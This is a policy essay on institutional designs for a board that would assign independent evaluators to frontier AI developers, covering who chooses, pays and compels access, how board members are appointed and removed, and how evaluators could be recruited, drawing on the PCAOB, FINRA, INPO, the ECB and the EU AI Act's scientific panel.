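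Connecticut and Virginia have taken smaller steps. Connecticut's pilot lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five verification organisations, whose certification would help companies in court without fully shielding them. Virginia has ordered a study. Registers and voluntary schemes like these are relatively cheap and would give a future board a list of organisations to recruit from, but they have no effect on a developer that declines to take part.

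### A self-regulatory organisation under federal supervision

A supervised self-regulatory organisation is a private, industry-funded body that sets binding rules for its members and is overseen by a government agency. The usual American model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), by Mark Thomas, describes how quickly the idea spread that year. Thomas, a law graduate who studies AI governance, proposed such a body for AI in April. In July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called in an essay for a federally supervised, industry-funded standards body, and told Axios he wanted it running by the end of the year. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator,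 modelled on FINRA and reporting to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) had already adopted the structure in June, calling it a "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO). The FARO would set standards and oversee audits, but developers would "contract with independent auditors" themselves. At first the auditors would check only whether a developer had followed its own framework, using predefined sets of documents such as the developer's published model cards. The developer could respond to the findings before the auditor finalised the report and sent it confidentially to the FARO. Full audits against common technical standards would come later.

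Google's version, which would give auditors a predefined set of documents, would be a step backwards for an embedded evaluator. METR asked OpenAI for far more, the same access as an employee studying similar questions. Google argues that standard sets make audits consistent and protect intellectual property. That is reasonable for a paperwork audit, but it would let the developer decide in advance where problems might be found.

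Thomas complains that the existing proposals did not describe who would check compliance, so it is unclear who would choose the evaluators under Hassabis's and Bessent's plans. His own design is much closer to what a pool board needs. The organisation's permanent enforcement staff would audit each developer from data selection to monitoring after release. Models would have to pass a set of safety evaluations before use, even if the developer meant to use them only in-house. The organisation would therefore choose, employ and pay the evaluators, with money from a charge on companies that provide computing power. A developer could appeal an adverse decision to the organisation's board, then to the supervising agency, then to a federal court.

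Thomas argues that a private organisation could hire better people than a government agency. He estimates that a high-quality AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress in practice allows for civil servants. A private board would also have somewhat more protection from politics than an independent agency, whose leaders the president can now remove at will. Industry experts can draft technical rules faster than officials, and the supervising agency could impose its own rule if the experts failed to respond adequately to a request.

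The developers could end up controlling their own regulator. To prevent this, Thomas would give independent governors a narrow majority on the board and let the supervising agency enforce the rules directly if the organisation did not. He also expects developers to want their rivals scrutinised. That is plausible when a strict rule would hurt one company more than another, but if the rule would cost all of them money, they would share a reason to keep it weak.

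FINRA is only a partial precedent. It oversees a large industry, whereas an AI body would begin with a handful of members, so offending any one of them would be more likely to damage the whole organisation. Thomas also points out that Congress has repeatedly used this form for technical industries, including futures trading and the electricity grid. His examples are good evidence that legislators are comfortable with it, but they do not show that its inspectors would be tough enough on AI developers. The permanent staff he proposes would also not be a pool drawn from several organisations, although a statute could let evaluator organisations lend people to it.

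### Making developers buy insurance

The essay in AI Frontiers objects that, under the licensing schemes, developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. A verifier that is too lenient may then keep its fee and win more work. The essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own capital when they assess a developer. If they are too lenient, they charge too little and lose money when the claims arrive.

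The insurer would presumably choose the evaluators or employ its own, and the developer would pay through its premiums. The insurer could refuse cover unless the developer granted access, and the developer could not legally operate uninsured, so no official would have to order access. This helps address the problem of developers shopping for lenient evaluators. A developer could still look for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would be risking its own money.

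An insurer's incentive to assess risk weakens for the largest disasters, which are the main reason for having evaluators. Once losses exceed an insurer's capital, someone else bears the rest, so the insurer has little financial reason to distinguish a very bad outcome from a worse one. Insurers also set prices most reliably from long records of claims, and AI catastrophes have no such record. Insurers would need to hire evaluators from the same small field as everyone else. An insurer with a good assessment of a developer's risks would have a commercial reason to keep it from rival insurers, so the public might learn very little.

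Insurance and a pool could work together. A board's evaluators could examine every developer and give insurers the same findings, which would save each insurer from building its own team. Insurers could then charge a developer more until it fixed a problem, even if the board had no power to require the fix.

### A public commission with its own pool

A single statute could let a public commission choose the evaluators, pay for their work and order developers to admit them. This would be the simplest way to take these decisions away from developers, but it would be hard to get through Congress. Thomas calls a new independent agency "the hardest legislative lift" and thinks it could take years to set up.

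His objection about pay is weaker against a pool than against an ordinary regulator. If the evaluators remained employees of METR, Apollo or another organisation, the commission could buy their time by contract instead of giving 36 people civil-service jobs. It would still need its own staff who understood the work well enough to assign it and notice when it was poor. It might need only a dozen such people rather than several dozen, but even a dozen are hard to recruit on government salaries.

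Political control is a more serious problem. An American president could replace commissioners who displeased him or a developer friendly to him, and the power to choose every evaluator would make the commission tempting to control. Thomas concludes that the board should be private to keep it independent. But this argument concerns the American federal government. Another country, or possibly an American state, could create a commission whose members were harder to remove.

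A commission would also have to decide what counts as a competent evaluation. David Manheim and colleagues argued in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) that publishing audit standards is not enough and can even do harm, because inconsistent standards proliferate and soon fall behind the technology. They proposed a standing board to keep developing and updating audit methods, as bodies in other safety-critical industries do. They wanted auditors to examine the whole development process as well as the finished system.

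Their board would set the methods, and a pool board would send the evaluators. One body could do both, and it would learn quickly from its own evaluators which methods had stopped working. But it would also have to judge its own work whenever someone asked whether those methods were adequate. AB 1405 forbids auditors from judging their own work, and it would be odd to allow a board that sends out evaluators to do so. A small separate standards board would probably be worth the extra trouble, provided the evaluators could depart from its standards when they found something the standards did not cover.

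The table lists each scheme's answers. "Presumably" marks an answer that follows from how the scheme would work but is not stated in its text or proposal.

| Form | Who chooses the evaluators | Who employs them | Who pays | Who can compel access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public commission with a pool | The commission | Evaluator organisations, the commission or both | The commission, from public money or a levy | The commission, by order |
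| Self-regulatory organisation (Thomas) | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation, from a charge on computing providers | The organisation, with a federal agency behind it |
| Self-regulatory organisation (Google) | The developer | An audit firm | Presumably the developer | Unsettled; auditors see predefined documents |
| Licensed verifiers (FRONTIER Act) | The developer, from a licensed list | The verifier | Presumably the developer | The US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general, in court |
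| Voluntary verifiers (SB 813) | The developer, if it wants one | The verifier | The developer may pay | Nobody |
| Audit duty (Illinois SB 315) | The developer | The auditor's firm | Presumably the developer | The auditor has a statutory right to necessary materials |
| Register (AB 1405) | Presumably the company under audit | The registered auditor | The company under audit may pay | Nobody |
| Compulsory insurance | Presumably the insurer | The insurer or a contractor | The developer, through premiums | The insurer, by refusing cover |

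### The powers a board needs

Whatever its form, a board that sends evaluators into developers needs at least these powers:

1. To place evaluators of its own choosing at a developer for a period it sets, after hearing any objection to an individual.
2. To decide what the evaluators examine, including security incidents and models that the developer uses only internally.
3. To require documents, code, internal messages and working access to systems, and to rule on any exception the developer claims.
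4. To have evaluators interview any employee or contractor in private, with legal protection for those who talk.
5. To order a developer to comply within days, and to penalise it or restrict its work if it refuses.

The FRONTIER Act already contains much of the third power and some of the others. It explicitly covers internal use and gives verifiers access to "personnel", but section 5 does not guarantee private interviews or protect employees from retaliation, which is a significant gap after the dismissals at OpenAI.

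The bill also shows how hard it is to choose a sanction. A developer at the threshold for "very large" has revenue of about $4.6 million a day, so a penalty of $1 million a day would hurt. For a developer with twenty times the revenue, the penalty would be about 1 per cent of daily revenue, and the developer might accept that to keep evaluators away from an important training run. The Attorney General would also have to go to court to collect the penalty. By the time a judge ruled, the developer might have finished the run and released the model.

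A power to stop work would be more effective. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, a final one up to 90, and a violation could cost $10 million a day. But refusing to admit an evaluator is not itself such a risk, and the Secretary might lack the evidence for an order because the developer had kept the evaluators out.

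Thomas's design avoids this difficulty, because a developer may not use a model until it has passed the required evaluations. A developer that obstructed the evaluators would delay its own release, so the board would not have to prove that the model was dangerous. The evaluators would also need a deadline, or an understaffed board could hold up a release. The design works better for finished models than for training, where there may be no obvious point at which to require permission.

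The board does not need to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The FRONTIER Act leaves emergency decisions to the Secretary of Commerce and requires the verifier to refer an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. A pool board could adopt the same arrangement. Developers would still fight over access, but they would have less reason to contest every finding if the evaluators could not also stop the release. Legislatures would also be easier to persuade to create a board that investigates than one that can close down a product.

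### What was politically possible by December 2026

No federal law had created any of these bodies by the end of 2026. In September, LegiScan listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with no action recorded since its referral in July. In the executive branch, a draft order had stalled by December, and President Trump's Super Intelligence Force was working on its report under a 120-day deadline.

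The president could set up a provisional body without Congress. Thomas suggests using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies, to bring developers into a self-regulatory body with protection from antitrust law. The government could then buy AI only from companies that met the body's standards. Developers that wanted government contracts would have a good reason to join, but others could stay out. Thomas accepts that a full version needs legislation. The provisional body would be useful mainly for testing how to assign evaluators before a statute made participation compulsory.

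States could act sooner, but Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop them from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning third-party audits and independent verification of catastrophic risk. The sponsors' summary lists the Illinois law among the laws the bill targets. If Congress passed the bill as introduced, it would replace the only American audit requirement then in law with a stronger one, but it would also prevent states from trying pools of their own.

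The easiest way to create a pool board may therefore be to amend the FRONTIER Act. The bill could require a very large developer to admit a licensed verifier assigned by an independent board, instead of retaining one itself. The licensing rules, rights of access and penalties could stay largely unchanged. The bill already lets a verifier subcontract specialised work, so a board could assemble people from several organisations, with one of them taking responsibility. Payment would have to go through the board, and the clauses on interviews and refusal would need strengthening.

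Such an amendment would be short but would probably lose the bill some support. Fathom wants verifiers to compete, and Google wants developers to contract with their own auditors. Anthropic, however, has proposed a system for assigning evaluators. A compromise might let developers choose freely for the annual compliance audit while the board assigned the verifiers who judge whether the safeguards are adequate. A developer can gain much more from a friendly auditor who judges whether its written rules are good enough than from one who checks whether it followed them.

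## Appointing and removing board members

Whoever can appoint or dismiss board members can indirectly influence which evaluators each developer gets. Two American bodies offer working models, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. The PCAOB inspects the work of listed companies' auditors and disciplines them. *US SEC overhauls board of US accounting watchdog* (Prentice, 2026) recounts that Congress created it in 2002, after accounting scandals and audit failures had led to the bankruptcies of Enron and WorldCom. *Putting Power Back Into Separation*, an essay defending the law, says Congress wanted the PCAOB to be independent of the accounting profession but under the SEC's complete control.

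### Seats, nominations and appointments

The PCAOB has five members, all full-time. FINRA has 22 governors, 12 representing the public and 10 the industry, according to Thomas. Five full-time members could settle a dispute over access within days, which matters when a developer is about to release a model, but one absence removes a fifth of the votes. A board of 22 is less affected by absences but harder to assemble at short notice.

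A board that gives every developer a seat grows quickly. With six developers, it would need eight independent members to match FINRA's margin of two, or 14 members in all. Thomas would have the developers jointly elect a smaller number of industry governors, which would also make it harder for one company to push rules that mainly hurt its rivals. He accepts that each founding developer may need its own seat at first for political reasons. A legislature could also give developers no seats. The PCAOB reserves none for audit firms and takes outside advice through separate advisory groups.

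The SEC advertises for PCAOB candidates. In July 2025 its chairman, Paul Atkins, invited applications by email, and the SEC's Office of the Chief Accountant ran the selection. In *Statement on Commencement of Appointment Process for Five Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Seats*, Atkins (2025) encouraged people interested in "efficient stewardship" of the PCAOB's resources to apply, and complained that the PCAOB's budget had grown much faster than the SEC's. An appointing authority can evidently influence who applies. The SEC must consult the chair of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary, but it makes the decision itself.

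Thomas would take most of this power away from the government. A nominating committee with an independent majority would send candidates to the full board. A candidate would need the votes of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent governors. The supervising agency could veto the winner, but its approval would not be required. This method cannot produce the first independent governors, since there would be no sitting independent governors to vote for them. Thomas suggests that the statute either name them or set up a selection committee drawn from industry, the supervising agency, civil society and politics.

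The double majority would prevent either side from packing the board, but it would also give developers a veto over the people meant to stand up to them. If there were four industry governors, a candidate would need three of their votes, so any two could block an appointment. Over several rounds this would favour candidates whom no developer finds threatening. A time limit would help. If no candidate won both majorities within, say, 60 days, the independent members alone could choose from the committee's list.

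### Qualifications and conflicts of interest

The law that created the PCAOB, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, requires members of integrity and reputation who have shown commitment to investors and the public and who understand financial disclosure. Exactly two of the five must be, or have been, certified public accountants. If one of those two is the chair, that person must not have practised for at least five years before joining the board. The rule guarantees some knowledge of the profession while keeping accountants in the minority. Because of this rule, the SEC advertised a seat in August 2026 that was open only to people who had never been certified accountants, as Ervine (2026) reported in *SEC Launches Process to Appoint New PCAOB Board Members*.

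A similar rule for AI might require exactly two of the independent members to have worked for a developer. AI has no equivalent of the accountant's licence, so the statute would have to define the group by employment, for example as anyone who had been on a developer's payroll in the previous ten years.

Hassabis and Thomas disagree about who should fill the other seats. Hassabis wants a mostly independent board with winners of the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, and other experts, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Representatives of industry, government and open-source developers would join them. Thomas thinks governors need to understand AI, but that judgement, political skill and experience of adversarial oversight matter more. He would prefer someone more like an activist investor than an eminent academic. His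 description suits a board that mostly assigns people and rules on access. But at least a few members must be able to recognise a bad technical excuse, or the board will have to rely on the developer's explanation of why something is impossible.

PCAOB members may not have another job, share in an audit firm's profits or be paid by one, except for fixed retirement payments. Letting a retired partner keep a fixed pension makes sense because it does not grow when the firm gets a lenient inspection. Shares in an AI developer might well rise in value after a lenient evaluation, so a former employee should have to sell them before joining an AI board.

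FINRA uses a looser test. A public governor must have no material business relationship with a member firm, while an industry governor must have a current or recent association with one. An AI board would need to apply the test to evaluator organisations as well as developers, because it would choose among the evaluators and pay them. A member with a stake in an evaluator organisation could steer postings to it without having any tie to a developer.

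Such a test needs to be repeated. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy raise the concern of "composition drift", in which the conflicts of interest of a board's public representatives can change over time and draw the whole board's attention away from public priorities, even if those representatives keep their formal majority. For example, an AI board might still have five independent members on paper after one of them starts advising an investment fund that holds shares in a developer, or begins considering a job at that developer.

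The paper describes this as a persistent worry about FINRA but does not measure it. Still, the precautions take little effort. Members could declare their interests every year, including job talks and close relatives' holdings, and the statute could automatically remove any member who acquired a prohibited tie. Former PCAOB members may not practise before the PCAOB, or before the SEC on PCAOB matters, for one year after leaving. An AI board would also have to restrict employment at developers, because a former member can be very useful to a company without appearing before the board on its behalf.

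### Length of terms

PCAOB members serve five-year terms, one of which ends each year, and nobody may serve more than two terms. Staggering preserves experience and should stop a newly elected government from replacing everyone at once. But if a board had five independent seats on this schedule, an appointing authority in office for four years could fill four of them, reaching a majority in its third year. Limiting it to two appointments would require ten-year terms, with a seat coming up every two years.

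Ten years is a long time in AI. Dividing the appointments among several authorities would achieve much the same thing with shorter terms, though each authority might treat the members it appoints as its delegates. Thomas asks only for staggered terms of more than four years, which is enough under his scheme because the board largely chooses its own members.

A person who replaces a PCAOB member early serves only the rest of that member's term. This preserves the schedule of terms but can produce very short appointments. Steven Laughton joined in February 2026 for a term ending in October, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. A member with eight months left who wants to stay must please the SEC almost from the first day. The SEC avoided this problem for another seat in 2025 by offering the remaining three months together with the next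 full term. A statute for an AI board could require this whenever less than two years of a term remained.

### How the PCAOB lost its protection from removal

Congress originally allowed the SEC to remove PCAOB members only for good cause, and the president could remove SEC commissioners only for good cause. In 2010 the Supreme Court rejected this arrangement by five votes to four in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB*. According to SCOTUSblog's *Free Enterprise Fund and Beckstead and Watts, LLP v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, the Court found that the two layers of protection together left the president with too little authority to ensure that officials carried out the laws faithfully. The Court struck out the board members' protection, which allowed the SEC to dismiss them at will, and left the rest of the PCAOB intact.

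The change affected who served and for how long. In *PCAOB Welcomes New Chair, Board Members Amid Historic Pay Cuts*, Daniel Goelzer, a founding PCAOB member, told the journalist Soyoung Ho (2026) that it became customary to replace the board when political control of the SEC changed. He said Congress had imagined a body of technical experts, but after the decision it was harder to see the members as chosen and kept purely for their expertise.

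The latest replacement began in July 2025. The SEC announced that the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, had resigned, but Appel (2025) reported in the trade publication Compliance Week that Atkins had fired her. A day later Atkins invited applications for all five seats, including some whose terms had years left. On 30 January 2026 the SEC named Demetrios Logothetis, a retired partner of the audit firm Ernst & Young, as chair, along with three other new members. Only George Botic, who had been acting chair, kept his seat.

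The SEC also pressed the PCAOB, through its budget, to cut the chair's annual pay from $672,676 to roughly $323,000 and the other members' pay from $546,891 to about $317,000. Goelzer thought lower salaries might usefully discourage applicants who mainly wanted the money, but might also put off qualified people who earned more in private work. A body that can cut members' pay can also put pressure on them without dismissing anyone. A statute for an AI board could tie pay to a published benchmark and forbid cuts during a member's term.

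Ho reported that observers expected the new leaders to regulate more moderately and to reflect more of the audit profession's views. Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026) reports that in August the new leaders planned to close the office that represented investors' interests. House Republicans had wanted to dismantle the PCAOB in 2025, but it survived. According to the PCAOB's *All Updates and News Releases* (2026), it approved a strategic plan to 2030 and its next annual budget on 19 November 2026. It also continued inspections and enforcement.

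Staggered terms gave the PCAOB's members little protection once the SEC could dismiss them at will. Their terms were set to expire at different times over five years, yet the SEC installed a new majority less than seven months after Williams left. A new administration could do the same to an AI board without amending the statute.

### After *Trump v. Slaughter*

In 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. The law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection was unconstitutional. The majority reasoned that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties, and that the president must be able to remove anyone who exercises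 that power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of federal commissions at will.

A federal evaluation board that could order developers to admit evaluators would almost certainly fall under this rule. On the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors, but it did so because of the central bank's distinctive history, which a new AI board would not share.

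The decision leaves Congress two possible openings, both narrow. The Court distinguished the power to seek relief in court from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely assist Congress. The members of a board that only investigated and reported to Congress might therefore keep their protection from removal. But the Court treats investigation as an executive power elsewhere in the opinion, so this argument could fail. Even if it succeeded, some other official would have to force an unwilling developer to let the evaluators in, and the president could dismiss that official.

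The other possible exception covers "inferior officers", who work under a superior whom the president can remove. Earlier decisions let Congress protect some of them from removal, and the Court did not expressly decide whether Congress still can. If so, Congress could have the Secretary of Commerce appoint the board and allow dismissal only for cause. However, the Court had already limited this exception to officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. Board members would probably not qualify, because they would direct evaluators at six companies.

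Thomas proposes a private non-profit corporation whose board members only the board itself can remove. The corporate form alone is not enough to avoid the constitutional limits. The Supreme Court applied them to the PCAOB even though, by statute, it is a non-profit corporation and not a government agency, and its members are not federal officers. Unlike the PCAOB, Thomas's board would not have its members appointed by a government agency, which would make it much closer to FINRA. That probably improves its chances in court, though no court has ruled on such a body for AI, and having Congress name the first members would weaken the distinction.

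Thomas's design would also leave the president considerable influence, because the president controls the supervising agency. The agency could veto new members and would have to approve the rules and the budget. A hostile president could not remove all the members quickly, but could gradually leave the board short of members and money.

The main objection to private control is that the public would lose its say over people with power over important companies. Chief Justice John Roberts argued in *Slaughter* that voters must know whom to blame when officials use power badly, and must be able to remove them. Critics made a similar complaint about the PCAOB from the start. Bader and Berlau (2005), in *The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, called it an "unaccountable entity". At the time, defenders could answer that the SEC had complete control. Thomas cannot, because his design is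 meant to limit such control. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy add that allied governments would hesitate to accept an industry-funded American body as an arbiter of international standards.

If a private board whose members could not be dismissed at will kept sending weak teams to a dangerous developer, voters could change the government and still have the same board for years. But letting a president dismiss members freely would not make the board accountable for good evaluations if the president wanted a favoured company left alone. The better compromise is to protect individual members but open their decisions to scrutiny. The board could publish its reasons for each appointment and removal and report annually to the legislature, as the PCAOB does through the SEC. Developers and evaluators could challenge its decisions in court, and the legislature could still amend the statute or abolish the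 board.

The statute should also limit the board's power to remove its own members. If a simple majority were enough, four industry members could expel an independent member who caused them trouble with just one other vote. A safer rule would allow removal only for proven misconduct or a prohibited conflict of interest, and would require a majority of the other independent members as well as a majority of the whole board.

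### Vacancies

The PCAOB's statute reduces vacancies by keeping members in office after their terms end until the SEC appoints a successor. A seat can still stay empty for months after an appointment. The SEC appointed Kyle Hauptman in January 2026, but he was still running the federal agency for credit unions and had to wait for a replacement there (King & Spalding, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis and Board Members Calabria and Laughton Sworn In*, 2026). He took his seat on 10 August (Hagy, *PCAOB swears in new board member*, 2026). The PCAOB seems to have had no more than four sworn members for over a year after Williams left.

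A missing member does more damage on a board divided between independents and industry. Suppose an AI board has five independent members and four from industry, and each group votes together. When all nine vote, the independents win 5 to 4. If one independent leaves, the vote is tied 4 to 4. If two leave, industry wins 4 to 3. The same happens when independents are ill or have to withdraw because of a conflict of interest.

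A developer that wants to keep evaluators out may need only a tied vote, because tied motions normally fail. The board could reverse the effect of a tie by having its staff propose postings that take effect unless a majority votes against them. If one independent seat were empty, a 4 to 4 vote would then leave the posting in place. If two were empty, industry members could still cancel it.

An ordinary quorum, which sets how many members must be present, does not solve the problem. If the quorum is five, the seven members left after two vacancies can meet and industry wins. A quorum of eight would stop that meeting, but it would allow the 4 to 4 tie, and any two members of a full board could halt its work by staying away. A supermajority rule would not help much either. If decisions needed six votes, neither industry nor the five independents could pass anything alone. The Congressional Research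 Service suggests both rules to limit one-party control of federal commissions, but warns that they can make an agency slow or unable to act.

Two other rules work better. The first caps industry votes at one fewer than the number of independent votes, with industry members taking turns to stand aside. The second provides for two alternate independent members, appointed in advance after passing the same conflict checks, who step in as soon as an independent seat is empty or its holder cannot vote. The table lists independent votes first.

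| Independent seats empty | No special rule | Cap on industry votes | Two alternates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5–4 | 5–4 | 5–4 |
| One | 4–4 | 4–3 | 5–4 |
| Two | 3–4 | 3–2 | 5–4 |
| Three | 2–4 | 2–1 | 4–4 |

Alternates are preferable for short absences because nobody loses a vote. They would need a retainer and regular briefings, or they would know too little to vote on technical matters. The cap could then apply only if no alternates were left, with at least three independent members present so that two people could not decide for the whole board.

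A larger independent majority would also help. On a board of six independents and three industry members, the independents would still outvote industry 4 to 3 with two of their seats vacant, without any special rule. FINRA's margin of two would survive one such vacancy, but a second would leave 10 votes on each side.

Alternates would also remove an incentive to delay appointments under Thomas's method. On the nine-seat board, two industry members could block every candidate for an empty independent seat and so preserve the tie. If an alternate already held the seat with a full vote, the industry members would gain nothing by delaying.

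## Recruiting evaluators from several organisations

A board with 36 posts to fill could hire its own evaluators, borrow them from developers or from evaluator organisations, or keep a list of outside experts to call on when needed. The board would direct the work in every case, but the arrangements differ in who pays the evaluator's salary and who decides on the evaluator's next job.

| Source | Who directs the work | Who pays the salary | Where loyalty is likely to lie |
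|---|---|---|---|
| The board's own employees | The board | The board | With the board, unless they hope to join a developer |
| Secondees from developers | The board, during the posting | The developer, perhaps with a refund from the board | With the developer, where they expect to return |
| Staff lent by evaluator organisations | The board, though they bring their employer's methods | The organisation, with a refund from the board | With the organisation, which may want good relations with developers |
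| Listed experts | The board, one task at a time | Their main employer, with a fee from the board | With their main employer and their professional reputation |

Reimbursing a developer for the salary of an employee it lends does little to change that employee's loyalty. If Google lent an engineer to the board, a manager at Google would still decide on the engineer's promotion a year later. Thomas would accept people on loan from developers only on the technical committees that draft rules, where they would keep his proposed regulator's expertise up to date. The American nuclear industry, however, has let companies' staff review other companies' plants for over four decades.

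### Reviewers from other nuclear companies

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body, in 1979, a few months after the Three Mile Island accident. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO, which reviews each plant roughly every two years.

Before a visit, the review team studies the plant's performance data, recent incidents and the findings of the previous review. About twenty people then spend roughly two weeks on site. An INPO employee leads the team, which includes "peers", who are engineers and operators from other companies' plants. The reviewers divide the work by subject, such as maintenance or radiation protection. They watch people doing their jobs, run control-room crews through simulator exercises, and interview staff. They compare their findings with INPO's written standards and discuss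 them with the plant's staff as they go, which helps catch factual mistakes early. They then present their conclusions to the company's senior executives. The company must respond with a plan for correcting each weakness, and the next review team checks whether the company has corrected them.

INPO also gives each plant an overall rating from 1, the best, to 5. It does not publish the ratings or reports, but it tells the chief executives of the other companies how a plant performed. A poor rating therefore embarrasses an executive in front of peers. It can also cost the company money, because the utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

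Confidentiality makes it easier for plant staff to be frank with visitors from another company, but it also prevents the public from seeing whether a weak plant is improving. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO criticised the management for years in the 1980s without much effect. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's private pressure worked only after the shutdown, when it sent the company a damning letter about its management and the top executives left early in 1988.

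American nuclear plants became much more reliable in the decades after 1979. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations probably deserves some of the credit, but the regulator also tightened its rules and the operators gained experience, so it is hard to say how much.

AI developers mostly lack the two reasons nuclear companies had for letting outsiders in. The nuclear companies believed that another serious accident anywhere could close all their plants, so each had a stake in the others' safety. Most utilities were also regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so a visiting engineer learned little that would help their employer win customers from the company they visited. A catastrophe at one AI developer might well lead to strict rules for all of them, but a smaller failure at Anthropic would send some of its customers to OpenAI. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks reading Anthropic's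 training code could also save OpenAI months of work.

An AI board should therefore copy INPO's procedure but avoid recruiting developers' current employees for postings. It could put one of its own employees in charge of each team, judge developers against written standards, and check facts with the developer's staff during the visit. Insurers could use its findings as the nuclear insurer uses INPO's. Developers' staff could still help by training evaluators or building common test software outside any rival's offices.

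### The European Central Bank's joint teams

Banking supervision is a closer parallel to borrowing staff from evaluator organisations. Since November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the euro area's most important banks, which number more than a hundred. Each bank has a joint supervisory team of ECB staff and staff from the national authorities in the countries where the bank operates. An ECB coordinator leads the team and generally does not come from the country where the bank is headquartered.

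Under the rules that the ECB adopted in 2014, national members must follow the coordinator's instructions on the team's work, but they keep their duties at their national authority, which also pays them. The national authority chooses whom to send, though the ECB can require it to change its choice. An official in this position could hesitate to press for a measure that would embarrass a large bank at home, or to criticise colleagues who supervised that bank earlier. Mixing officials from several authorities under an outside coordinator reduces the risk that all of them hesitate for the same reason.

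Organisations that lend staff may not send enough good people. The European Court of Auditors found in 2016 that the ECB depended heavily on staff from national authorities and had too little control over the composition and skills of its teams. Evaluator organisations would also be tempted to keep their best people for their own projects. The board should be able to interview candidates, refuse them and contribute to their annual appraisals, and the loan agreement should prevent the organisation from recalling someone mid-posting without good reason.

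Borrowing evaluators would also strain the organisations that lend them. If six organisations each supplied six evaluators, METR would give up more than 12 per cent of its full-time staff and Vals AI about 20 per cent. Both would have fewer people to research the new tests that the board's own evaluators would need. Capping each organisation's share, perhaps at a quarter of the posts, would spread the burden and keep the board from depending on one lender and its preferred methods.

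Evaluator organisations are less independent of developers than national authorities are of banks. If one of METR's staff wrote a harsh report while on loan, the developer could withhold the free compute and early access to models that METR needs for its other projects. The board cannot remove this pressure entirely, but it could avoid sending staff to a developer that their home organisation is negotiating with.

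### The EU's scientific panel

The scientific panel set up under the European Union's AI Act is probably the nearest thing to a statutory pool of AI evaluators. Its 60 independent experts advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and can also take part in evaluations. But they keep their ordinary jobs, and the panel does not post them to developers.

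The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the scientific panel to 60 members and requires an open call for candidates. It reserves at least four-fifths of the places for nationals of EU countries, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Each of these countries may have at most three members and should have at least one if it has a suitable candidate. The Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) asked for a doctorate or equivalent experience, and for proven expertise in at least one of eight areas. These range from testing models' capabilities to measuring computing power and preventing the theft of model weights, and a team of six at one developer could not have a separate specialist for each.

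The European Commission took almost a year to recruit its scientific panel of independent experts. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the call for applications ran from 16 June to 14 September 2025, and the Commission announced the members on 1 June 2026. The members were part-time advisers who did not have to leave their jobs. A board that needed people to move into a developer's offices should probably allow at least as long.

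The nationality rules allowed up to twelve members from other countries. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists eleven such members, from countries including the United States, Britain, Canada and China. The Commission was evidently willing to look widely for expertise. A national board with a stricter citizenship rule could not appoint some of these people.

Members serve for two years and can be reappointed. Suitable candidates who were not appointed go on a reserve list, from which the Commission can replace anyone it dismisses. *Article 68* of the AI Act (as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) bars members from seeking or taking instructions from anyone when performing their tasks. This is a strong formal protection, but the Commission decides which tasks to give them and whether to renew their terms.

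The conflict rules depend mainly on disclosure. During their term, members may not be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. (The Act uses "provider" to mean a company that develops AI and puts it on the market, which includes far more companies than the leading developers.) Candidates must also declare jobs, consultancies and research support from the previous five years, current holdings above €10,000 or 5 per cent of the votes in a company with an interest in the field, and relevant interests of their partners, children and parents. The European Commission publishes members' declarations. A declared interest does not automatically disqualify a candidate; officials may reject the candidate, or appoint them but exclude them from particular discussions and votes.

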